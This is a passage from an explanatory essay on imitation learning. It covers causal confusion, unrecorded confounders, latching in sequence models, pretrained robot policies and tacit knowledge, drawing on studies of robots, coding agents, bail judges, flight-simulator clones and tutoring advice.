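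In *What Matters, When?*, Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that a simulated robot, also trained with ACT, had learned how to move an object much better than it had learned which object to move. Its task was to move an object to a container, and it succeeded 99.7% of the time in clean scenes. With three other objects of the target's colour nearby, it picked the right object only 39.2% of the time. After a correct pick, it lifted the object 93.8% of the time, and it placed 95.5% of those it lifted.

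### Is the problem really about causes?

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) argues instead that these failures are another case of covariate shift, made worse because the learner's actions affect its later inputs.

They point out that in de Haan's experiments the recorded situation included everything that influenced the expert. p(action | situation) and p(action | do(situation)) are then the same, as long as "situation" means everything that was recorded. In the brake-light example, the two probabilities were 97% and 5% only because the calculation ignored the road. If a pedestrian is ahead, the driver brakes whether the light is on or off. The log also has one frame a minute in which the driver starts to brake and the light is still off. With enough of those frames, a sufficiently flexible program would learn to brake for the pedestrian.

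On this view, the program fails because it has too few data or cannot represent the expert's policy. It therefore makes some errors, and feedback multiplies them. A car that brakes once by mistake receives its own braking as an input, which makes it more likely to keep braking. Spencer and colleagues sort problems into three regimes:

| Regime | Can the learner represent the expert's policy? | Does the expert reach every situation the learner will reach? | What the learner needs |
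|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Doesn't matter | A large enough log |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least occasionally | The log and a simulator |
| Hard | No | No | An expert who can answer questions |

For the Goldilocks regime, the paper proposes running the learner in a simulator to see which situations it reaches, then giving recorded examples of those situations more weight. If the learner reaches a situation 100 times as often as the expert did, each example of it counts 100 times. The engineer then retrains the learner and repeats the process. The paper proves that if the weights are accurate enough and mistakes do limited harm, the loss grows only in proportion to the horizon, H, without asking the expert anything new. Reweighting can't help with situations that have no examples in the log.

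They also found that plain cloning did well on common benchmarks. After 25 demonstrations it scored 3,258 in Hopper against the expert's 3,554, and −107.8 in MountainCar against −99.6. In HalfCheetah it slightly beat the expert. Cloning also did reasonably well when they repeated experiments in which de Haan and others had reported poor results, this time with stronger optimisation and different networks. They take this mainly as a criticism of the benchmarks, which they think are so easy that they don't reproduce the trouble engineers have with real robots. Because cloning already did so well, their own method had no room to show an improvement on these benchmarks.

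The disagreement affects what to collect next. If Spencer and colleagues are right, a longer log and a larger network may be enough in the easy regime, and engineers can leave the dashboard in the image. If the learner instead relies on a false cause that more data won't correct, someone has to question the expert or run trials. Spencer and colleagues accept that more data won't fix the problem when the log omits something that influenced the expert.

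I think recording more is most likely to help when the log includes moments where the cue or the cause is present without the other. In the brake-light log, this happens each time the driver starts to brake, so more driving gives more evidence for telling them apart. Chen's demonstrations always included the six extra cubes. More demonstrations of this kind, however many, would never show the task without the cubes, and neither account gives a reason to expect that collecting more would help.

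### Has pretraining removed the problem?

De Haan's networks learned only from the demonstrations. Many current robot policies start from a model already trained on a vast number of images and texts, and often on other robots' recordings. Engineers call these policies *vision-language-action models* because they take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Such a model might already have learned that an order for a burger and fries is not half finished just because there is only one burger on the table.

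*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested almost exactly this in simulation with three pretrained policies, π0.5, GR00T-N1.6 and Being-H0.5. Every training run started with two burgers, and the operator packed one before packing the fries. The test run started with one burger and the same instruction. The policies skipped the burger and went straight for the fries. In training, there had been a single burger on the table only after the first step was done.

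The instruction can also become a misleading cue. In another task, the word "red" had always gone with a downward reach. When the researchers put the red object at the top, GR00T-N1.6 chose it in only 5% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two objects. Making a policy rely more on its instructions is therefore not a complete solution. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) also warns that stronger reliance on language may not help a robot reach an object that has moved.

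Pretraining does help somewhat, but the benefit did not show up when the test scenes closely resembled the training scenes. *Unmasking the Illusion* also compared versions of one policy on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with that close resemblance. The policy succeeded 97.4% of the time without pretraining and 97.2% with pretraining on both robot and vision-language data. In CALVIN, where the test environment was new, the pretrained version completed an average of 4.09 of five tasks in a row, compared with 3.67 without pretraining.

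*PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding more demonstrations. It trained π0.5 further on a real robot that had to put a named object into a named container. Going from 125 to 1,000 demonstrations raised the success rate from 30% to 48%. In separate trials with a distracting object near the camera on the robot's wrist, the robot went for that object 74% of the time after 125 demonstrations and 66% after 1,000. When its gripper closed on nothing, it still lifted in 86% of trials after 125 demonstrations and 80% after 1,000. With only 50 trials of each kind per policy, the small drops in these two error rates could be chance.

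The robot made these mistakes because of a pattern in the demonstrations. As the operator reached for the right object, that object filled the wrist camera's view, so the most prominent object was always the correct one. Liu and colleagues describe this with a measure of information, I(d; e | s), where d is the decision, s is the shortcut cue, and e is the evidence that ought to settle the decision. If the measure is zero, the evidence does not improve a prediction of the decision that already uses the cue. Collecting more demonstrations with the same pattern leaves it at zero.

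They then added distracting objects to the wrist camera's images without changing the recorded actions, described the demonstrations in more detail, and included correctly labelled pieces of random and failed movements. With 1,000 demonstrations, success rose to 96%, and the two kinds of error fell to 14% and 18%. With only 125 demonstrations, the success rate was 48%, as good as with 1,000 before the changes.

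Removing the misleading input, in this case the robot's wrist camera, did not work. In a comparison with 500 demonstrations, it cut how often the robot chose distracting objects from 68% to 12%, but overall success fell from 42% to 26%. Unlike a driver, who can do without a brake light on the dashboard, the robot needs its wrist camera to see what it is picking up.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) deliberately built a false cue into the training data. In LIBERO, one group of tasks appeared only from cameras on the left and another only from cameras on the right. After the researchers swapped the views, a policy built on a pretrained vision-language model never completed the task in its instructions. It often did one of the tasks associated with the camera view instead, scoring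 0.73 on the researchers' measure of this error. After a similar swap, a real robot followed the instruction in 29.7% of trials and did the task suggested by the view in 47.2%.

To fix this, the researchers first trained a separate network on recordings with altered viewpoints, backgrounds and image quality, so that it learned to represent the same movement in the same way however the scene looks. The robot's policy then learned to predict that representation a few moments ahead and used the prediction to choose its actions. In simulation, success after the swap rose from zero to 58% and the error score fell to 0.05. On the real robot, success rose to 80.2%, and the researchers saw no case of the robot doing the task suggested by the view.

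Training the program to ignore certain differences works when engineers know which ones don't matter, but that can depend on the task. Kim and colleagues note that a background pattern may be a false cue in one setting and an important part of the scene in another. In a refund claim, a photograph's blur could be either, and an engineer who trains the program to ignore it is assuming that the clerk had no good reason to care about it.

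## What if the person acted on something the log left out?

The refunds clerk may have refused a claim for a reason that never appeared on the screen. A courier may have phoned to say that the lamp arrived intact. A supervisor may have said in the corridor to be strict until the end of the month. Or the clerk may think that nobody deserves a refund on a half-burnt candle. Each of these is an *unrecorded variable*, something that influenced the clerk's action but isn't in the log. If it also affects how well the action turns out, researchers call it an *unobserved confounder*. The courier's news is an unobserved confounder because refunding an undamaged lamp costs the shop £40 unnecessarily.

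The camera in the brake-light example recorded the pedestrian, but here the cause of the person's action is missing from the log, and it will also be missing from a longer log of the same kind.

### The tail light that a drone cannot see

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) takes its main example from drone footage of motorway traffic. The footage gives the position and speed of every car, and an engineer could use it to train a program to accelerate and brake as people do. But the drivers were also watching the tail light of the car in front, which isn't visible from above.

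Suppose the light is on half the time, you can't tell from the footage when, and braking is right only when it is on. The driver brakes exactly when the light is on, so is always right. A clone learns that drivers brake in half of the moments that look like this one, so it brakes half the time too. It brakes with the light on in a quarter of all moments and keeps going with the light off in another quarter, so it is right half the time. Another million hours of footage would only make its estimate of how often drivers brake more precise. Braking more or less often wouldn't help either, because a program that brakes with probability p is right with probability 0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is.

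If the light is on only 20% of the time, the clone is right in 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of moments. A car that never braked would be right more often, in 80% of moments, but it would be unsafe to ride in.

An engineer can't tell from the log whether this driver is any different from one who brakes at random. The same problem arises with a clerk who approves nine out of ten claims that look identical in the log and refuses the tenth. If the clerk refuses claims on a whim, a program that refuses one in ten at random does just as well. But if the clerk refuses exactly the claims that the courier has warned about, the program catches only a tenth of the false claims and turns away a tenth of the honest customers. The log is the same in both cases, so the engineer has to find out from another source what the clerk was responding to.

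### When can copying still work?

Engineers can write down what they know about influences in a *causal diagram*, which has a point for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable affects another. Zhang and colleagues call the expert's performance *imitable* if the diagram and the log are enough to work out a policy that gets the same results as the expert, with the same frequencies, in every world that fits the diagram. Their test has three steps:

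1. Draw the diagram, including influences that the log lacks.
2. Delete the arrows leading out of the action, so that the action and the result are connected only through things that affect both.
3. Look for a set of recorded variables, available to the learner before it acts, that blocks every remaining route between the action and the result.

If such a set of recorded variables exists, a clone trained on those variables alone will match the expert's results. Otherwise, in some worlds that fit the diagram, no method will. The drone footage has no such set, because a route runs from the driver's action back to the tail light and on to the result, and no recorded variable blocks it. But if a driver speeds up when a good song comes on the radio, and the song has no other effect on the journey, the clone only has to speed up equally often to match the driver's results. An unrecorded reason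 therefore doesn't always harm the clone's performance, although the engineer still can't learn from the clone why the driver sped up.

Recorded variables can sometimes stand in for the missing one. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a self-driving car that has cameras but no microphone and learns from drivers who respond to other cars' horns. In the paper's simplified version, the front, rear and side views are each equally likely to be clear or occupied, and a horn sounds when an odd number of them are occupied. A learner with all three views can work out whether a horn sounded and copy the driver perfectly. Without the side camera, it can't tell whether the number is odd or even, so every policy is right only half the time.

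Extra variables can also do harm. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the learner could see the front car's speed and whether a car on the left was braking. The left car's braking looked like a useful clue because it responded to the hidden tail light, but it also responded to the weather. The driver being copied did not adjust to the weather. A learner that used the left car's braking did so indirectly, and the weather also affected the results. When the learner used only the front car's speed, its distribution of results differed from the driver's by 0.0018, where 0 is a perfect match. When it also used the left car's braking, the gap was 0.2937.

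When a diagram fails the test, the numbers in a particular log may still make imitation possible. The log must record a *surrogate*, which stands in for the unrecorded result rather than for the tail light. Suppose a refund decision affects the shop's fortunes only through whether the customer comes back, and the log records that. If 80% of customers would return after an approval, 30% would return after a refusal, and 60% of the clerk's customers did return, then a program that approves 60% of claims gets the same rate, since 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%. The 80% and 30% are hard to find because they have to describe what would happen if somebody imposed the decision, and simple counts from the log may mix this up with the effects of the courier's call. Zhang and colleagues give an algorithm that looks for cases where these figures can be calculated from the log. Even then, the program matches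 the clerk's overall results but may approve different customers' claims.

A hidden variable may also matter only some of the time. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash, 2023) gives the example of a log that omits the speed limit. A clone learns an average of the expert's speeds, which could be too fast for a winding road and slow enough to cause jams on a motorway. In heavy traffic the limit doesn't affect how the expert drives, so the clone can still match the expert there. Knowing such exceptions can make imitation possible where the ordinary test rules it out. But deciding whether it is possible becomes NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large diagram. A simple version of the idea may be enough for the shop. If the supervisor only ever phones about claims over £500, the log of smaller claims isn't missing any of those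 calls.

### Several decisions in a row

A learner can make a later decision exactly as the expert would and still fail because of an earlier one. Kumor and colleagues prove this with a two-step example that can be pictured as a parcel depot.

A worker has to put each parcel on one of two belts. A colleague phones and names a belt, but is right only half the time. The worker puts the parcel on that belt. If it is the wrong one, a lamp lights up and the worker moves the parcel to the other belt, so every parcel ends up on the correct one. The log records the belt, the lamp and the move, but not the phone call.

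A clone starts by choosing a belt at random. At the second step it copies the worker perfectly, moving the parcel when the lamp is lit and leaving it otherwise. But the lamp only shows whether the belt named on the phone is the correct one, and the clone's parcel is on the named belt only half the time. Half of its parcels therefore leave on the wrong belt, and no other policy would let it do better.

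An older test, which checks each decision as if the expert had made the others, detects no problem here. Kumor and colleagues instead work backwards from the last decision, replacing the expert's later decisions with the learner's before checking each earlier one. Their test also allows for mistakes that stop mattering. For example, if the worker at the second step could read the correct belt from a label, it wouldn't matter where the parcel started.

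Running this test on a task with a thousand steps would mean analysing a diagram with thousands of points. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, run it on a short slice of the task and reuse the answer at every step. They prove this is correct if influences reach back only a fixed number of steps and the same causes operate throughout. They combine the chosen inputs with methods that let the learner practise in the environment, because a learner that clones behaviour using the right inputs can still drift away from what the person would do.

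Their test tasks put simulated robots in mazes. One was a four-legged "ant" moving in a hidden wind. The expert knew which way the robot was facing, while the learner had a compass instead, which the wind disturbed. The compass helped to predict the expert's turns in the recordings, but the test excluded it because its reading also depended on the wind. A humanoid robot had a similar problem with a vibration sensor and hidden earth tremors. The researchers then changed the wind and the tremors. The learners without the sensor also took in a short window of recent steps.

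| Success rate | Expert | Cloning with the sensor | Cloning without it | Best method without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6% | 0% | 77.9% | 90.7% |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9% | 0% | 39.8% | 58.9% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8% | 5.4% | 10.4% | 24.7% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |

The ant results are striking, but little can be learned from the humanoid results in the large maze, where even the expert nearly always failed. Before the wind changed, learners with the compass scored about as well as those without it, and sometimes better, so an engineer who tested them only under the original conditions would have had no warning. The method also depends on somebody supplying a correct causal diagram. The researchers could write one down for a simulated ant, but drawing one for an office requires already knowing that people get phone calls about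 claims, and roughly what the calls are about.

### When the hidden context changes

Sometimes the log lacks a variable that the learner can see once it is deployed. To protect privacy, the shop might delete from its log whether each customer is a business or a private person, but still show this on the live screen. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) study this situation in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*. They call the missing variable the *context*, and assume that it stays fixed for a whole run and that the expert acts as well as possible.

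Suppose half the customers are businesses and the rest are private customers, and the clerk refuses every late claim from one group and approves every late claim from the other. If the log doesn't record which group a customer belongs to, it shows only that the clerk refused half of the late claims, and either group could be the one refused. Tennenholtz and colleagues call the policies that fit the log equally well the *ambiguity set*. They prove that the log can't narrow this set while the mix of contexts (here, business and private customers) stays the same, because each policy in the set would be the best one under some reward function. If only one of the two policies is right and a program picks between them at random for each customer, the expected result is at least the average of the best and the worst.

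If the mix of customers is uneven, the refusal rate can show which group the clerk refused. If 30% of customers are businesses and the clerk refused 30% of late claims, the clerk must have refused the businesses. But this only works if the mix was the same when the shop made the log. If 70% of customers were businesses that month, the clerk refused the private customers, and an engineer who assumes today's mix will build a program that does the opposite of what the clerk did.

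The paper proves that such reversals are possible whenever the context has no effect on what happens next and there are at least as many contexts as actions. The log is then useless for imitation unless somebody knows the old mix or the reward. The problem is easier if businesses behave differently later in a claim, for example by sending purchase orders, because the log then contains evidence of which customers were businesses. The confusion also does no harm if refusing a late claim is equally good or bad for both groups, because any policy that matches the clerk's overall pattern of situations and actions then earns as much reward as the clerk. Here too, every kind of customer the program will meet must have been present in the clerk's data.

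Reward feedback solves the problem because the competing policies produce the same log but different results. A program that refuses the wrong customers receives a lower reward, which it can use to correct its policy. Tennenholtz and colleagues give the learner a reward for each action plus a bonus for resembling the expert, and resample the expert's records so that the mix of unrecorded factors matches present conditions. They prove that this method reaches an optimal policy even if the mix has changed in an unknown way. But the shop must decide what to reward, and some customers will get the wrong answer while the program learns.

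### Mistaking a guess for evidence

A learner that never sees the context directly may be able to infer it over time. If the supervisor announces at nine o'clock that today is a strict day, a trainee who missed the announcement can tell by mid-morning from the supervisor's reactions. A clone can infer the wrong context because it has learned to predict from everything that came before, including its own actions.

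*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the error with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on these choices learns, correctly, that whichever box the expert opens has the prize in it. When the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random, treats the choice as if the expert had made it, and becomes certain that it will get the prize, though the true chance is still one half. The model's choice isn't evidence about what is in the boxes because the model, unlike the expert, didn't know when it chose. In the notation from the brake-light example, the model uses p(prize | box 1) when it needs p(prize | do(box 1)). The error largely disappears when the situation itself makes the task clear.

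*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) shows that one wrong guess can matter because feedback may not soon correct it. In the paper's test, one of five options is correct for the whole run, and after each choice the learner gets a signal that is sometimes wrong. Suppose the expert picks the correct option 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, and the signal is wrong 20% of the time. The learner picks option A at random and gets a negative signal.

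A negative signal is four times as likely if A is wrong as if A is correct, so the chance that A is correct should fall from 20% to about 6%. But a clone also treats its own choice as if the expert had made it. An expert would be 36 times as likely to pick A if A were correct (90% against 2.5%). This outweighs the signal, and the clone's estimate for A rises to 69%. If it picks A again and gets another negative signal, the estimate rises to 95%. Swamy and colleagues call this *latching*. In one of their experiments, a clone stayed with its first choice for 2,000 steps and so succeeded in only a fifth of runs, no better than chance. Small changes in the task can cause or prevent latching. If the signal were wrong only 2% of the time, a negative one would be 49 times as likely when A is wrong, which is enough to outweigh the factor of 36.

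Learners that trained on their own runs did not latch. Some could ask the expert what to do next, as in DAgger, and others practised in the environment. In the five-option test, they matched the expert whenever the signal carried any information. To match the expert more generally, a learner must be able to recover from its early mistakes and eventually identify the context. A supervisor's instruction that applies all day may meet these conditions, but the tail light does not, because it changes from moment to moment and leaves no trace in the footage.

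Past records can also help with disturbances that the expert never noticed. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes facts that only the expert knew from noise hidden from both expert and learner. This noise can create false patterns in the demonstrations. The paper's method uses earlier parts of each run to correct for the noise, and it did better than earlier causal methods in simulated control tasks.

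Language-model agents also read their own earlier output, so they could make the same mistake. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that agents built on small models tend to repeat a tool call just after seeing it fail. This looks like latching, but the cause may be different, because language models tend to repeat any text they have recently read. Deleting the failed call from the agent's context prevents the agent from copying it, but also deletes the information about what went wrong.

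Further training after the initial text prediction may help. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that models with such training implicitly recognise text they have produced themselves, and that what they write next is much less varied. A model needs some ability to recognise its own text if it is to stop treating its guesses as an expert's. But the drop in variety could equally be a sign of latching, so the result doesn't settle whether these models avoid the error.

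### Rules that nobody wrote down

Coding agents face unrecorded rules when they join an established software project. *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on specialised projects by having it write missing functions that would pass each project's tests. Using DeepSeek-V3.2, the agent solved 19.1% of the tasks. Giving it all the existing code that the correct solution relied on raised its score by a relative 19.9%. Adding the agent's own summaries of that code raised it by only another 4.8%.

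In one task, the agent had to set up a system that finds relevant passages and uses them to answer questions. The project wrapped every question in a standard template before converting it to numbers for the search, so the stored passages needed the same template. Nobody had written this down, and the agent left the template off. It also didn't register its language model in the shared directory where other parts of the program would look for it, so those parts used a default model instead. The agent's code ran without an error message but passed none of the tests. Its reasoning showed no sign that it suspected anything was missing, and it never looked for either rule.

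PRAXIS, the paper's method, uncovers such rules by having the agent rewrite functions that the project already has, compare the new versions' output with the originals', and turn the differences into short written rules. When the agent later opens related code, the relevant rules appear automatically, because an agent that doesn't know it lacks a rule won't search for one. With PRAXIS, the agent solved 32.1% of the tasks. Its score rose from 16.0% to 42.8% with GPT-5.5 as the model, but only from 25.9% to 27.5% with Qwen3.6-Plus.

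Jiang and colleagues call these rules tacit knowledge, although each can be stated in a sentence once someone has noticed it, unlike skills that people struggle to put into words. The method also needs the original functions for comparison. A refunds program could similarly process old claims and find differences between its decisions and the clerk's, but it could not recover the supervisor's remark unless the remark had left a pattern in the clerk's decisions.

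### Was the missing reason a good one?

So far, the expert has always used the unrecorded information well, but real people may not. Bail hearings provide a way to check this. Judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial see and hear things in court that never enter the data. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) showed that an algorithm can nevertheless do substantially better than a judge working alone.

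*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges in a large American city who could override an algorithm's recommendation. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Because cases were assigned to judges almost at random, the paper estimates these missing outcomes from the records of more lenient judges. It then compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge does not look worse merely for being lenient.

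On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random whom to override. Ninety per cent did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better.

The researchers also trained a model to predict the judges' release decisions from the recorded information, which left out whatever the judges noticed only in court. The skilled judges did better than this model, so their unrecorded information was probably helping. The less skilled judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, because leaving out the unrecorded influences improved those decisions.

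A survey of the judges suggests what some of those influences were. When deciding whether to require money for bail, the skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford, while the less skilled gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. A refunds clerk who has just been deceived by a fraudster might become harsh in the same way. The log would show the same unexplained refusals as for a clerk who had just spoken to the courier.

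## Does a log capture skill that people cannot put into words?

An experienced refunds clerk may look at a photograph of a broken lamp and suspect that the customer broke it on purpose. When asked why, the clerk can only say that the photograph looks wrong. The log includes the photograph, unlike the courier's phone call, because it appeared on the clerk's screen. But the log doesn't record how the clerk interpreted the photograph, and the clerk can't explain it.

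*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that a person or group uses but cannot fully put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers into a curve towards that side. For a given tilt, the sharpness of the curve has to be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at half the speed the curve must be four times as sharp. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it wouldn't keep a beginner upright.

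If Polanyi is right, an engineer can't capture every skill by asking experts for their rules. The engineer could record the experts instead, because a skill has to show in what they do. How well this works depends on why the experts don't put their knowledge into words. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge.

*Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but don't. The clerk may want to keep it secret, may assume that everyone knows it, or may never have noticed that it matters. Many unwritten conventions in software projects are like this. A log can capture such knowledge if it regularly affects recorded actions, as when the clerk always checks the delivery address before approving an expensive claim. Asking the clerk is usually quicker, but only if somebody knows what to ask.

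*Somatic* tacit knowledge is in the body, like a cyclist's balance. To capture it, a log has to record what the body sensed and did, in enough detail and with accurate timing.

*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people learn it by taking part in that community. A cyclist in traffic needs to know when drivers will give way, which differs from city to city. A clerk needs to know how much wear customers will accept in a dress sold as "nearly new". One clerk's log contains only a sample of this knowledge, and the community's standards may change after the recording stops.

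Workplaces usually pass on tacit knowledge by having beginners work with experts. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2026) models an economy where people can acquire it only this way. In the model, automating beginners' tasks can slow growth even if no beginner loses a job, because fewer beginners work with the best experts. A log that captured the experts' skill would give beginners, or programs, another way to learn it.

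### Recording pilots instead of questioning them

Early researchers in behavioural cloning hoped that logs would capture skill that people cannot put into words. Donald Michie, a founder of the field, described cloning as reconstructing skills from records of human performance. Sammut gives the example of container crane operators, whose loads swing on long ropes. Some operators work much faster than others, and faster than automated systems, but they cannot explain how.

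Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) tried the method on a flight simulator in *Learning to Fly*. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) reports that three people each flew the same route 30 times. They took off, levelled out at 2,000 feet, made two turns, lined up with the runway and landed. They steered with a mouse and used keys to control thrust and flaps. Whenever they changed a control, the software recorded the change along with the plane's position, speed, heading and tilt. This produced about 90,000 records.

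The log did not record what had prompted each action. A pilot takes at least a second to react to something sudden, and often acts on where the plane is about to be. Pairing each action with the situation at the same instant would therefore teach the wrong link between situations and actions. The researchers couldn't tell which moment the pilot had responded to, so they used a fixed delay and paired each action with the situation a short time earlier.

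A program then turned the records into "if … then" rules, with separate rules for each pilot, each stage of the flight and each control. One pilot's take-off rule was roughly:

- If the nose is more than 4 degrees above the horizon, hold the stick level.
- Otherwise, if the plane is moving, pull back hard.

Because of the built-in delay, the nose usually rose to about 11 degrees, close to the pilot's result. In the left turn, one rule tilted the wings and another pulled the nose up more strongly as the tilt increased. Neither rule referred to the other, but together they produced a coordinated turn.

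The clones could complete the flight and flew very smoothly. The people's records contained lapses of attention and the corrections that followed, and simplifying the rules removed many of these. The less skilled bail judges also did worse than a model of their own decisions, so a copy can sometimes do better than the person it copies.

The researchers did not build an autopilot from interviews for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show that one based on the pilots' descriptions would have flown worse. The log also supplied only the handling of the controls within each stage of the flight. People specified the rest explicitly by dividing the flight into seven stages, telling the pilots what to do in each, and writing the code that decided when to move to the next. Cloning didn't make the skill easy to explain, because the full sets of rules were often too large to understand. A clone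 could also fail completely in a situation unlike those in its log.

Bodily skill is easier to record in a simulator than in a real plane. These pilots had only a screen to look at, and the log contained many of the numbers used to draw the picture. A pilot in a real cockpit also feels the plane accelerate and the controls resist, and a log of positions and speeds would not include those sensations.

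### What position records leave out about touch

Suppose a robot arm presses a scraper against a hard table, and its controller behaves like a spring. The force is F = k × (x_command − x_actual), where k is the spring's stiffness, x_command is how far down the operator told the arm to go, and x_actual is how far it got. If k is 1,000 newtons per metre, a command to go 3 millimetres below the table's surface produces a force of 3 newtons, and a command to go 10 millimetres below produces 10 newtons. The scraper is in the same place both times, so a video or a log of actual positions would look almost the same, but a log that includes the commands would show the difference. When a person scrapes by hand, there is no such command to log, so recording how hard they press requires a force sensor.

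The learner also needs to sense what the person sensed. For example, someone might loosen their grip because they feel a glass start to crack. If the log doesn't record that feeling, the learner can copy the person reliably only when another signal, such as the camera image, provides the same information.

Sight can partly replace touch. By changing only the training data, PerturBot made a robot much less likely to lift its gripper after closing it on nothing. A person would avoid that mistake by feeling that their hand was empty, but the robot improved without a sense of touch.

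Other signals have no obvious sensor. In *Tacit Signal Infrastructure*, Yuan (2026) argues that experts often notice slight changes in trust or tension that task logs leave out, and suggests recording experts' impressions over long periods. Yuan gives no data on how often such signals affect a decision, but the argument fits office work, where a clerk may hear hesitation in a customer's voice that a keystroke log won't include.

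### Can a model explain experts better than they explain themselves?

The flight clones performed a skill without explaining it. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model could turn a log into useful written advice.

The data were 700 short extracts from maths lessons with children in grades one to five. Each extract ended with a child's mistake and a novice tutor's reply. For an earlier study, expert teachers had written what they would have replied instead. This makes the data richer than an ordinary log, because the experts responded to situations that novices had reached, much as in DAgger.

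The earlier study also included interviews with four expert tutors, whose accounts were condensed into three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Each step came with a list of options, such as providing a hint or encouraging the student.

Cho and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o 320 of the extracts, with the novices' and experts' replies, and asked it to write down the experts' thinking as steps. The version they later showed to people had eight steps, including acknowledging the child's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another try. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote one set without seeing any extracts, and another from the extracts but limited to three steps, like the interview version.

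They then tested the advice by having GPT-4o use it to reply to 122 new mistakes, and having people with no experience of tutoring maths use it to reply to five mistakes each. They had preregistered the study, meaning that they filed their plan in advance. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. It also scored its own replies for how human they sounded.

| Advice | GPT-4o's gain over no advice | People in the novice test | Novices' shortfall against experts |
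|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99 | 0.84 |
| Steps from expert interviews | 0.47 | 87 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, no extracts | 0.43 | 85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps from extracts, limited to three | 0.62 | 94 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's steps from extracts, no limit | 0.72 | 91 | −0.09 |

The unrestricted steps from the extracts did best in both tests. They beat the interview steps by 0.25 points when GPT-4o wrote the replies and by 0.52 when novices did. In a simpler analysis of the novice test, the advantage was 0.41 to 0.44. Novices with this advice scored slightly above the experts (a negative shortfall), but the 95% confidence interval for the shortfall runs from −0.78 to 0.61, so the result doesn't establish that they were as good.

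About four-fifths of the advantage that novices with GPT-4o's steps had over those with the interview steps came from their scores for caring, which were 0.82 points higher. The two groups' scores for usefulness did not differ statistically significantly. GPT-4o's second step was to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60% of replies in that group opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". In the interview version, encouragement was one of many options. A novice can easily follow an instruction to start with something kind, but asking a good probing question takes some of the skill that the advice is meant to teach.

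Cho and colleagues see their results as support for Polanyi, but the study gives better evidence that the log helped to recover relational knowledge, which the experts could have stated but didn't, or which the interviewers underemphasized. GPT-4o's advice consists of ordinary sentences, so all of it can be put into words. An expert tutor could surely have told an interviewer to praise the child first.

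Some of the advice may not have come from the log. The steps that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any extracts did about as well as the interview steps, presumably because its training data already included a lot of teaching advice. When GPT-4o wrote the replies, general tips from two university web pages also scored about as well overall as the steps from the extracts. The tips did better on caring, though for one of the two pages the difference could be chance. The steps from the extracts did better on usefulness, by 0.40 and 0.60 points, so the log seems to have added something specific to teaching maths. When GPT-4o could search all 420 training extracts, its steps also scored higher overall than the general tips.

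Eight experienced tutors checked the scoring by rating 40 of the replies. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, their agreement with GPT-4o was 0.79 for caring and 0.54 for usefulness. Other language models gave broadly similar results as judges. The scores therefore measure how kind a reply sounds more reliably than how much it would help. The study did not measure whether the replies would help children learn maths, because no child received them.

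### What do written criteria miss?

Cho and colleagues turned a log into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much is lost in doing so. They collected 317 million human judgments on 2.8 million texts and set up 42 prediction tasks in seven fields. The judgments came from ordinary activity, such as conferences accepting papers, moderators removing jokes and readers voting for stories.

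The paper compares three ways of predicting the judgments:

- Programs measure features of each text. A few run real checks, such as whether a change to some software passes its tests, but nearly all measure surface features such as length and structure.
- Written criteria are added to the programs. A language model scores each text on criteria such as whether every step of a mathematical argument is justified.
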